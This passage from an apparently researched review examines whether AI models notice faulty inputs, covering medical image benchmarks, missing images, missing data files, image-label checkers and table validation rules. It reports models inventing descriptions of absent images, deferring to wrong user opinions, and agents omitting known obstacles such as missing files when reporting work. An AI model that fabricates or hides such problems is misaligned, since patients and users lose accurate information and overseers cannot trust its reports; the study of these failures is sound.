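The text that accompanies an image can also be wrong. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, using a benchmark called Med-CP. They took multiple-choice questions about medical images and added a user's opinion favouring a wrong answer, along with the user's stated level of confidence. In one version, the user also gave a reason, which another AI model had made up to support the wrong answer.

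| Model | No opinion | Wrong opinion | Wrong opinion with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| Grok | 86.6% | 73.5% | 61.9% |
| Gemini | 87.7% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 82.3% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 51.4% | 37.1% |

The models deferred more on harder questions. MedGemma-4B's accuracy at grading lesion severity fell from 47% to zero. Opinions written in the style of a radiologist or a teaching physician lowered accuracy more than those in the style of an internist or a researcher.

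Some deference is reasonable, since correct opinions improved the models' answers and a doctor's opinion is usually more accurate than a random guess. In the misleading versions every opinion was wrong, which would be unusual in a real hospital. Still, Gemini could read most of these images correctly without an opinion, so it should have lost fewer than 31 points if it had weighed the opinion against the image. The best response would be to answer from the image and point out the disagreement, because a mismatch between text and image is also one of the few signs that the image belongs to another patient. Xue and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their scores don't show whether the models pointed out the disagreement.

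Text can even change how a model rates an image's quality, which is itself an input check. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026), in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, asked models to rate medical images while varying the accompanying description. Mentioning a prestigious institution raised the ratings of the same image, and describing the equipment in negative terms lowered them. The rating should depend only on the image itself, though the models may have learned a real pattern, since old equipment does produce worse images on average.

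Irrelevant features of the picture have a similar effect. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compared five models' stated quality ratings of ordinary photographs with what a probe (a simple program trained to read a model's internal state) could extract from the same model. The stated ratings depended too much on colourfulness, which had almost no relation to human judgments of quality in one large set of photographs, and too little on sharpness, which had a strong one. The models apparently had better information about quality than their answers conveyed. The same may not be true of X-rays, which would need to be tested separately.

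### Files that nobody has prepared

In all the tests so far, a person had already found the image, converted it and matched it with a question. In *Solve the Missing First Step*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead gave nine models raw folders from 100 medical datasets, along with tools for opening files and running code. For each of 1,939 samples, the model had to find the right source file, convert it into an ordinary image, and record the scan type, body part, labels and origin.

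In this test, which included more recent models, Gemini 3 Flash successfully completed 48.6% of the samples, Claude Opus 4.6 30.5% and GPT-5.2 23.6%. The pass mark was not very demanding, since a record could pass with a score of only one half for content accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the first draft of the reference answers, which six people then checked and corrected.

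Many of the failed records still had the right basic structure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% for structure but only 53.7% for agreement with the verified content. A program that checked only for missing fields would pass many records with the wrong labels or source. The test shows how a model working on its own could create an invalid input and then diagnose from it. It doesn't measure whether models detect faults, because Chen and colleagues didn't plant any for them to find.

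### Not seeing, not comparing, and always finding something

At least three different failures lie behind these results, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the model does not see the fault. This is likely the case for artefacts on MRI scans and for some of the rare anatomy. Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure it was supposed to count. It drew the right number of boxes for 84% of the ordinary images and 10% of the rare ones, so looking for each part separately did not help. The researchers also found that in two open models, the internal representation of a rare image was often close to that of an ordinary one, though they warn that their method could have blurred small details. If a model does not pick up the relevant detail, instructions to be careful won't help, and a purpose-built image classifier may work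 better.

In other cases the model has the information but does not check its answer against it. GPT-4o could tell where the lettered organs were, but did not use this to correct its textbook answer. Mayer and colleagues produced the reverse failure by telling GPT-5 that an image probably showed a particular rare anatomy and that it should answer otherwise only if the image gave direct evidence. This hint raised accuracy on rare images from 44% to 95% when it was true, but when it was false, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 42%, from 80% without it. It might help to have the model describe the image before it sees the label, the request or the doctor's opinion, and then compare them. Asking for a description first within a single prompt did not close the gap between rare and ordinary anatomy, so the two steps may need stricter separation.

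Models can also fail by finding something wrong with every image, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with the clean grids. Larger models did this too. When Mayer and colleagues asked ten models whether they could see anything atypical, most of the models said yes to most of the ordinary images as well as to the rare ones. Some of the ordinary images may have contained other abnormalities, but that is unlikely to explain so many yes answers.

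A cautious model can seem skilled in the same way. In a small follow-up with 70 images, the researchers asked for a clinical decision that depended on the anatomy, such as whether to call a second resuscitation team for a possible twin birth. GPT-5 was right for 89% of the rare cases and 23% of the ordinary ones, because it tended to choose the safer option regardless of the image.

If a test contains only faulty inputs, a model that always objects will catch every fault. A fair test therefore needs to include clean inputs and grade the model's explanation as well as its verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 99 of the 100 rare images atypical but gave the right reason for only about a third of them.

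## Do models notice when the image or file is missing?

Leading models from late 2025 often described images that nobody had sent, even though a missing image should be the easiest fault to catch because there is nothing to interpret. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, measured how often this happens. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes an absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing.

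The researchers wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. The researchers sent the questions to the models with no image and no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages.

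The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a structured report describing a normal chest X-ray. An invented normal result could be harder to catch than an invented disease, because it gives nobody a reason to order another test.

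The researchers then added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Testers often use instructions like this because they improve accuracy on real images. With it, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A model that followed the instruction literally would have reported that there was no visual evidence, but the instruction probably acted as another sign that an image was there.

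The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. Without it, models reported the missing image more often in consumer chat apps than through the programming interfaces that other companies' software uses, but adding it made the apps do about as badly as the interfaces. The line was false, so the test partly measures how much a model relies on the information it is given. But hospital software could easily send the same false line if it fills in a template and the upload then fails.

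Phantom-0 has no negative controls, but this matters less than in MedObvious, because a model that reported real images as missing would fail every ordinary image test.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They made each request 200 times, saying that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but the model named a disease more often than it gave those two responses combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

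The wording may have encouraged this, because people seldom ask for a "final diagnosis" of a healthy mole, and the images that doctors publish mostly show disease. The experiment also covered only one model and included the false attachment line, so we can't infer from it how often patients would receive such answers in ordinary use. But the model didn't default to a harmless answer, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could be told that it shows cancer.

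### High scores without any images

If models can describe images that aren't there, they may also be able to pass image tests without them. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score for each model on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions):

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

For example, the benchmark MMMU-Pro has 1,730 multiple-choice questions from 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them (47.9%) correctly without the images and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63%. The same calculation gives the following scores for three models on three benchmarks.

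| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63% | 73% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 67% | 75% | 49% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 71% | 71% | 47% |

Asadi and colleagues report average scores of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks and four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. They also write that, on every benchmark, every model got more from the text alone than it gained from the images. That would put every score above 50%, but by their own counts Gemini 3 Pro is just below 50% on two of the three benchmarks in the table.

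The mirage score also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Random guessing among MMMU-Pro's four options would get 25% right, a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's results lowers its mirage score from 63% to 45%. The problem is worse on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because the questions used were all yes-or-no. A model that scores 75% with images would get a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them.

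These scores also don't show whether the models noticed that the images were missing, because the instructions referred to an image as if it were there. On the multiple-choice medical and academic tests, the instructions also required the model to select exactly one answer.

Models can score well on some image benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described visual features, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

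The small model must have learned which answers tend to go with which wordings. The radiologists had no such practice, so the result doesn't show that the model would be useful in a clinic. But it does show that a convincing explanation is no better than a high score as evidence that a model looked at the X-ray.

### Why such tests may reward skipping the check

Benchmarks normally supply every image, so a model gains no points by checking that the image is there. If the text is enough to answer the question, it gains none by looking at the image either. And if an image does get lost, the model can still score points by answering anyway. GPT-5.1 would score about 48% on MMMU-Pro by answering every question without its image, and zero by reporting every time that the image was missing. A company that trains or selects models on such scores would favor models that answer even when the image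 is missing.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that, during training, models learn the most direct way to get the right answer, which may not involve using the image. They didn't test this hypothesis by training models in different ways.

Their remedy for benchmarks, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of the three benchmarks in the table. The models probably got many of these right by luck. If three models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions.

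The remaining questions, which every model got wrong from the text alone, give some idea of how much the images help. With the images, the models got 67% to 73% of these questions right on MMMU-Pro, so they were clearly using them. On MicroVQA they got only 15% to 23% right, about what random guessing among five options would give. The images hardly helped with the remaining MicroVQA questions, though those questions may simply be harder.

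### Telling the model that the image is gone

To find out which questions need an image, researchers usually remove it, tell the model so, and ask for a guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

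This is surprising, because the model had the same question plus one true and relevant fact. Asadi and colleagues think that a model told the image is missing reasons openly from the question and from what is generally likely, while a model that hasn't been told invents an image to fit the question. They think that inventing the image draws on patterns in the benchmark that the model doesn't use when reasoning openly. For instance, if questions about one type of slide usually had the same answer, the invented slide might show that answer even though the model never stated the rule.

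There are simpler explanations. The added sentence also asked for a written reason and conflicted with the standing instruction to answer from the image. The word "guess" may also have reduced the model's effort. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-5.1 and didn't vary these features separately.

Whatever the cause, the wording of a request seems to matter a great deal. If a request assumes there is an image, the model tends to describe one even when none is attached, but it answers from the text when the request says the image is missing. The model can evidently account for a missing image when told about it, but it doesn't reliably notice on its own. Software that passes images to a model should therefore count the images that arrived and state that number, not the number it expected.

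### Traces inside the model

A mirage reads like a genuine description, so detecting one might require looking at the model's internal activity. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried this with two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its response with the image as mirage-like, because the image had apparently made no difference. They labelled that response as not mirage-like if, when asked without the image, the model pointed out that it was missing. They then trained probes to predict this label from the model's internal activity while the image was present.

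To keep the probes from merely detecting topics, the researchers had another model reword each question four times. They kept pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question had produced one response of each type. These pairs show that a harmless change of wording can affect whether a model reports that it has no image.

On VQA-RAD, a simple probe predicted the label correctly 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 62% for Ovis and 59% for Qwen. The signal was weaker on other benchmarks, and the Qwen probe reached only 61% on three benchmarks combined. A probe that compared the model's activity with and without the image reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD. But the label depends on how the model responds without the image, so this probe's input may already contain part of the answer.

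Probes could be more useful for detecting when a model ignores an image than for checking whether one arrived, which doesn't require a probe. Zafar and colleagues found this failure when they swapped images. A probe accuracy of 61% to 75% is too low to rely on for detecting it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model may take the answer from the text and ignore the image. In others it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. They point to VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the questions that produced mirages as needing an image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. They argue that if the text of a VQA-RAD question doesn't contain the answer, the model must be getting it from somewhere else.

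The distinction between the two causes would matter in practice, because rewriting questions to remove textual clues would address only the first. But the evidence for the distinction is thin. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question without imagining anything. When the researchers trained separate probes for questions that seemed to need an image and for questions that didn't, the probes did not improve. The researchers present the two causes as a hypothesis.

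### Missing data files

The same shortcut exists in data analysis. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which work in steps and can write and run code, on three benchmarks that supply data files with the questions. When the researchers withheld the files, accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval. These appear to be relative drops, which would mean the agents kept about 60%, 56% and 13% of their usual accuracy.

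The differences probably reflect how easy the answers are to guess. QRData includes multiple-choice questions about statistics and cause and effect, where general knowledge helps. DAEval questions require short, specific results, which an agent is unlikely to produce without the data unless it has seen them in training. Nie and colleagues then excluded any question that at least three of five leading models could answer without the files.

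They counted correct answers but not how often the agents reported that the files were missing. An agent has a much better chance of noticing a missing file than a model has of noticing a missing image, because code that tries to open a missing file normally returns an error. An agent that gets this error and answers without mentioning it is leaving out evidence that the file is missing.

The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, describes OpenAI's safety tests of the model. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave responses classed as deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on some requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task.

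GPT-5 was still among the models that described missing images in Phantom-0. The results may not conflict, because the two tests used different questions and graders. Or the training may have helped mainly with requests like those it included. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-5 improved much less over o3, recognising 53% of them compared with o3's 44%.

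It is hard to tell how far newer models have improved on missing images. The tests of deception towards users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover coding and a broken search tool, but not missing images. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both of these later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle, and reports that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions. The word "known" implies that the models had often found the problem but didn't mention it. A user who receives a finished analysis would then have no way to tell that a file was missing.

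## Can a separate checker vet medical images first?

A separate checker can test medical images for particular faults, often with over 98% accuracy. But each checker covers only certain faults, and a flipped film or one from the wrong patient can pass most checkers.

The simplest design compares an image with its own metadata. Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, which attaches metadata such as the body part, projection and side. Staff enter much of this by hand and sometimes get it wrong. A classifier can predict one of these details from the pixels alone, and a short program then compares the prediction with the recorded value.

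Suppose a man is too ill to stand, so a technologist X-rays him in bed with the beam passing from front to back, but the record says back to front. A front-to-back film makes the heart look larger, so a reader who trusts the label may report an enlarged heart. The projection checker that Mitsuyama and colleagues built would shrink the film to 256 pixels on its longer side and use a neural network to give a probability to each of three projections (front to back, back to front, and from the side). If front to back had the highest probability, the program would warn that the label didn't match. A person would open the film and correct the label before anyone judged the heart.

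Mitsuyama and colleagues trained this checker on about 300,000 chest X-rays from two public collections and tested it on 87,510 from a hospital that supplied no training images. It identified the projection correctly in 98.5% of the test films, and whether the film was upright, upside down or on its side in more than 99%. A companion model sorts X-rays into seven categories, including chest films that cut off part of the lungs. It correctly classified 98.5% of films from a second hospital.

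These error rates are low enough to be useful because wrong labels are common. At the first hospital, 3.3% of chest films, or 33 in every 1,000, had the wrong projection label. A checker that errs on 1.5% of films would catch about 32 of those 33 and raise about 15 false alarms. It would do worse if it tends to misclassify the same films that people mislabel.

Some false alarms would come from patients with unusual anatomy. The checker sometimes mistook a back-to-front film for a front-to-back one because the patient really had a large heart, and it mistook some films of patients with severely curved spines for side views. These films are valid, so a warning should lead to a second look rather than automatic rejection.

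Commercial products already do similar work. Tariq, Vernooij and colleagues examined one in *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* (2026). It combines written rules with image analysis to replace missing or inconsistent labels. They reviewed its labels on 422 X-ray images and 1,503 series of CT images from a company that reads scans for about 40 British hospital trusts. Every label they checked on the 120 chest X-rays was correct. The tool also labelled the side correctly on all 182 knee images, including some left knees X-rayed from behind, which a hasty reader could mistake for right knees.

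The tool did less well on CT scans. It named the right body part in 83% to 100% of the studies it labelled, depending on the type of scan, but these figures exclude studies it left blank. For abdominal scans, every body-part label was correct, but 27 of 159 studies had none. A blank is safer than a wrong label, but the reader can't tell from it whether the scan is faulty or the tool couldn't classify it. The reviewer also saw the tool's labels while judging them, which may have inflated the results. If a tool replaces a wrong label without recording the change, it also removes the sign that something went wrong.

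### Left and right

The side of the body is harder to check than the body part, because the left and right sides look alike. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, trained a classifier to label X-rays of arms, legs and shoulders as left, right, or unknown if they had no readable side marker. On 2,822 new X-rays, it correctly labeled 97.5% of the lefts, 98.8% of the rights and 82.6% of the unknowns. It named a side for eight of the 46 unknowns, although the researchers had found no readable marker on them.

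The model's confidence in those eight answers was below 83%, so a stricter threshold would have excluded them. Filice and Frantz built a second model that locates the marker, and combined it with the first. The combination classified 99 of 100 new studies correctly and left one unclassified.

However, the classifier appears to rely on the letter on the film rather than the anatomy. The lead markers influenced its output most, and a technologist's initials could cause errors if they contained an R or an L. If a technologist X-rays the right hand instead of the left and marks it "L", the film passes because the order, the marker and the metadata all match.

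For paired body parts, a checker can't tell from the anatomy alone whether an image has been flipped, because a mirrored left shoulder looks like a real right one. *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model* (2026) uses this symmetry to standardize shoulder MRI scans. The researchers found the scans' side labels unreliable, so they trained a classifier to predict the side and flipped 406 of 1,192 scans to make them all look like right shoulders. This helps the diagnostic model, which then has to handle only one orientation.

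A chest is less symmetrical, so a flip is easier to detect. Ueda and Morishita cite a 2019 method by Sakai, Takahashi and colleagues that uses templates and averaged chest X-rays to prevent left-right flips. A patient whose heart really is on the right would presumably trigger a warning too. Mitsuyama and colleagues' checker has no category for mirrored films and would probably pass a flipped chest, since the image is still upright.

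Other checkers look for left-right errors in the written report. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract each body part and its side from a report. A rule-based program then compared these with the doctor's order. The program's dictionary records, for example, that a knee X-ray can show the thigh and shin bones, so the program would flag a right shin fracture in a report on a left knee.

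They tested this on 1,804 real reports from a separate hospital branch, 18 of which contained a left-right error. They also tested GPT-4o without the rules, asking it to judge each report itself.

| | Errors found | False alarms | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with GPT-4o, real reports | 16 of 18 | 7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone, real reports | 16 of 18 | 57 | 22% |
| Rules with GPT-4o, half the reports altered | 93% | Very few | 99.6% |
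| GPT-4o alone, half the reports altered | 95% | Few | 98% |

GPT-4o seemed excellent on the artificial set, where the researchers reversed a side in half the reports. On real reports, where only 1% had an error, most of its warnings were wrong. Nearly half of its mistakes came from misreading legitimate ways of writing a report, such as describing both sides together. The rules fixed most of these misreadings, but neither version uses the image. If the film is flipped and the report describes it faithfully, the text may still match the order. The researchers also counted ambiguous reports as correct because settling them would have required the images.

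### Matching a film to the patient

To detect another patient's film, a checker needs something to compare it with. Ueda and Morishita's software uses the patient's earlier chest X-rays. They trained a network on 57,452 films from 3,245 people to tell those people apart. It turns each film into a list of 1,280 numbers, and the software measures how closely the new list points in the same direction as the old one:

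similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. A result near 1 suggests that both lists come from the same person, and a result below a chosen threshold triggers a warning. The hospital doesn't have to retrain the network for new patients.

Ueda and Morishita report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the software is as likely to reject a same-patient pair as to accept a pair from different patients. It ranged from 0.06% on films from a Japanese screening programme to 3.0% on a public hospital collection. At that threshold, the software would catch at least 97% of mismatched pairs, while the radiologists at Emory, working without photographs, caught no more than a third. The comparison favours the software, though, because surgery had changed the way many of the Emory patients looked on film. And since misfiled films are rare, even a 0.06% false-alarm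 rate would produce almost as many false alarms as real detections.

The software was less accurate when the two films were taken from different directions. In a harder test, it had to find a patient's earlier film among those of 6,376 people. It succeeded 91% of the time when both films were taken back to front, but only about 71% of the time when one was taken front to back. That is a drawback for bedside films, which are often taken front to back and accounted for most of Emory's recorded mix-ups. Accuracy was also lower for young children, probably because the training films included nobody under 20.

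At one hospital, the software's top match was the right patient only about 75% of the time, but the right patient was among its top two matches 98% of the time. Ueda and Morishita explain that the hospital had given some people two patient numbers. The software had apparently matched films to the right person under the other number, and the test counted these matches as errors. Only a person who investigated the mismatches could have discovered this problem in the hospital's records.

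Matching might also reveal a flipped film, since the network's training included slightly tilted films but not mirrored ones. Ueda and Morishita didn't test this. The method can't be used on a patient's first visit because there is no earlier film for comparison.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier with a fixed list of answers has to choose one even when none applies. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) gives the example of a model, trained only on chest X-rays, that finds lung disease in a knee X-ray. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such inputs without a list of possible faults. It scores each image by how much it differs from the training images and rejects those that score too high.

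The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence and reject an image if no answer gets a high probability. Others use the features, which are the numbers that the network computes from the image before it answers. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest class of training images:

squared distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

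Here f is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for the class, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. The same difference from the average therefore counts for more in a feature that normally varies little.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The table shows four detectors' results on the unfamiliar images that most resembled the training data, such as those with a different tumour type or different surgical instruments. Each score is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

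| What the detector uses | Tissue slides | Surgery videos | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 56% | 50% | 54% |
| Distance, from the features just before the answer | 63% | 76% | 96% |
| Features and confidence combined (ViM) | 63% | 81% | 98% |
| Distance, from features at every stage of the network | 92% | 97% | 99% |

Confidence was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar images because the classifiers were often more confident about them than about familiar ones. For example, a model trained on gallbladder operations labeled some instruments "graspers" with an average probability of 79%, but the average rose to 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments used in operations on pigs.

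The best detector did well partly because the early stages of a network respond to colours and edges, which change with the scanner or staining method. It had also used examples of unfamiliar images to decide how to weight each stage. Its performance fell sharply when the slides came from the same scanner and hospital as the training data and only the tumour type differed. A wrong-patient film is even harder to detect. It can come from the same machine and show an ordinary chest, with nothing unfamiliar in the picture, because the error is in the match between the picture and the name.

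Detectors that use a network's features also miss what the network has learned to ignore. In the surgery videos, the detectors had trouble detecting moderate smoke, which often drifted over parts of the picture without instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that a network trained to identify instruments barely records what happens in those parts.

Training can also lead a checker to accept flipped images. Developers often add mirrored copies to the training data so that a model can handle more variation. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) did this when training a filter to separate photographs of the retina from other images. The filter was right at least 99.5% of the time on a separate test set. A simpler program was nearly as accurate, using 39 measurements such as how round the picture is and whether its corners are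 dark. Neither is likely to reject a flipped photograph of a retina, which is just as round and has the same dark corners.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on unrelated images, wrongly prepared images and images of diseases missing from the training data. In the chest X-ray tests, many methods could detect hand X-rays and side views, but none was significantly better than chance at detecting unseen diseases. This matters less for an input check, because an X-ray showing an unseen disease is still a valid image, but the diagnostic model behind the check may get it wrong.

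Separate checkers can also miss deliberate changes to a scan. Gutbrod and colleagues describe an earlier competition that included artificially altered scans, in which detection varied so much with the type of anomaly that no method was ready for clinical use. Those alterations were made for testing, not to deceive. A forger who erases a tumour leaves the body part, projection, side and patient unchanged, so the scan would pass all the label checks. A skilled forgery would also look like an ordinary healthy scan, so a detector of unfamiliar images would be unlikely to reject it.

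### Refusing photographs of the eye

Clinics already use automatic refusal when they screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and software either checks the photograph for signs of disease or reports that it is ungradable, meaning too poor to judge.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), an early field study, followed Google's system in eleven Thai clinics and found that local conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the programme referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients, but this figure combines referrals for ungradable photographs, disease and poor eyesight. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation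 of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable across several studies.

Software and specialists can disagree widely about which photographs to reject. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system in ten Danish practices, and *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested another at a rural health centre in India.

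| Setting | Refused by software | Ungradable according to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark (Krogh and colleagues) | None | 18.6% of images |
| India (Duggal and colleagues) | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |
| One study in the 2025 review | 36% | 16% |

The Danish system had a category for insufficient quality but put no photographs in it. It missed 5 of the 19 eyes with retinopathy. When Krogh and colleagues removed the photographs that specialists considered ungradable, it missed 3 of 15, so poor quality can explain at most two of the misses. Removing those photographs also left 20 of the 183 patients with no result. The specialists' standard was strict, because a photograph counted as ungradable if either of two reviewers thought so. The reviewers disagreed on about one in nine photographs.

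In India, the software refused only 4 of the 50 eyes that the human graders found ungradable. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and can spoil even a carefully taken photograph. The reason for a refusal matters because a patient with cataracts needs an eye doctor, while one who blinked only needs another photograph.

Refusing too many images can also lead to more referrals. In the study where the software refused 36% of images, it marked 41% for referral, compared with 24% under manual assessment. Requiring a complete set of images can also exclude people whose images are sound. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) found that missing images prevented IDx-DR from analyzing 7.8% of patients and RetCAD from analyzing 5.7%. IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, which is a problem for a patient with only one eye. RetCAD accepts as few as one image,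 from a single eye.

Many patients sent elsewhere never arrive. Duggal and colleagues tried to follow up 64 patients referred for signs of disease and reached 28 by phone. Only nine had sought care, and five of those had gone to places without eye services. Eleven said they couldn't go because of the harvest. Patients whose only problem was a bad photograph would have even less reason to make the trip.

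Immediate results seem to help patients follow up on referrals. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of referred patients attended when they got the software's result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for human grading. An immediate quality check also lets the nurse take another photograph before the patient leaves. A clinic that can retake photographs this way can use a strict checker, but where a refused image means a long journey, a strict checker may leave the patient with no examination.

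## Do models notice faulty tables, and what do validation rules catch?

AI models often miss table faults that change the answer, even when the prompt lists the kinds of fault to look for. Validation rules catch some of these faults every time, using almost no computation. But like the checkers for medical images, each rule covers only the fault that somebody wrote it for.

Companies that process a lot of data usually check it with software rather than relying on an analyst to spot errors by eye. Engineers write a schema that describes a valid table, and a program tests each new table against it. The schema names the columns and gives the type of each, such as number, date or text. It can also limit a number to a range, list the permitted values of a category, or forbid repeated values in a column. Cross-column rules compare the values within a row. Drift tests compare the whole table with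 earlier ones, for example by checking that an average hasn't moved much since last month. If a test fails, the program either blocks the table or lets it through with a warning.

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2025) illustrates common faults with a small table of taxi rides. The version below has five rides and three faults.

| Ride | Pick-up | Drop-off | Miles | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:15 | 08:45 | 5.3 | $18.50 |
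| 2 | 14:30 | 15:10 | 8.2 | $25.00 |
| 3 | 14:50 | 15:40 | 7.0 | −$28.75 |
| 4 | 16:20 | 16:05 | 3.0 | $11.00 |
| 5 | 17:10 | 17:30 | 6.4 | $14.00 |

Ride 3 has a negative fare, ride 4 ends before it begins, and ride 5's distance is in kilometres (it should be 4.0 miles). Suppose the company wants its average fare per mile, meaning total fares divided by total miles. The table as it stands gives $39.75 ÷ 29.9, or $1.33. If the minus sign was a typing error, the right answer is $97.25 ÷ 27.5, or $3.54.

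| Kind of rule | Example | Rides flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Miles and fares are numbers | None |
| Uniqueness | No ride number appears twice | None |
| Range | The fare is above zero | 3 |
| Cross-column | Drop-off is later than pick-up | 4 |
| Cross-column | The fare is between $2.50 and $5 per mile | 3 and 5 |
| Drift | Average distance is within 20% of last month's 5.5 miles | None |

The change of units is the hardest fault to catch, because 6.4 miles is an ordinary distance and 20 minutes is a plausible time for it. Correcting only the minus sign gives $3.25 per mile, which looks reasonable but is 8% too low. The fare-per-mile rule catches ride 5 only because someone set the lower limit above $2.19. The drift test would work if every distance were in kilometres, because the average would rise by 61%. With only one ride in five in kilometres, the average rises by 9%, which is too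 little for the test to detect.

Rules can also flag valid data. A negative fare may be a refund, and a ride from 23:50 to 00:10 breaks the drop-off rule if the table leaves out the date. Some real faults don't affect the answer. The times for ride 4 are wrong, but the average fare per mile doesn't use them.

A rule also doesn't determine how to handle a bad row. Even with the units fixed, dropping ride 3 gives $3.34 per mile, while correcting its fare gives $3.54.

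### Models that know faults are likely

RADAR, a Google benchmark, tests whether models can answer questions from faulty tables. Twelve data science experts found real tables on subjects from taxi rides to Olympic medals, cleaned them, and wrote questions about them, which produced 53 tasks. Programs then inserted one kind of fault at a time, in no more than 10% of the rows, and varied the size of the tables, giving 2,980 test items.

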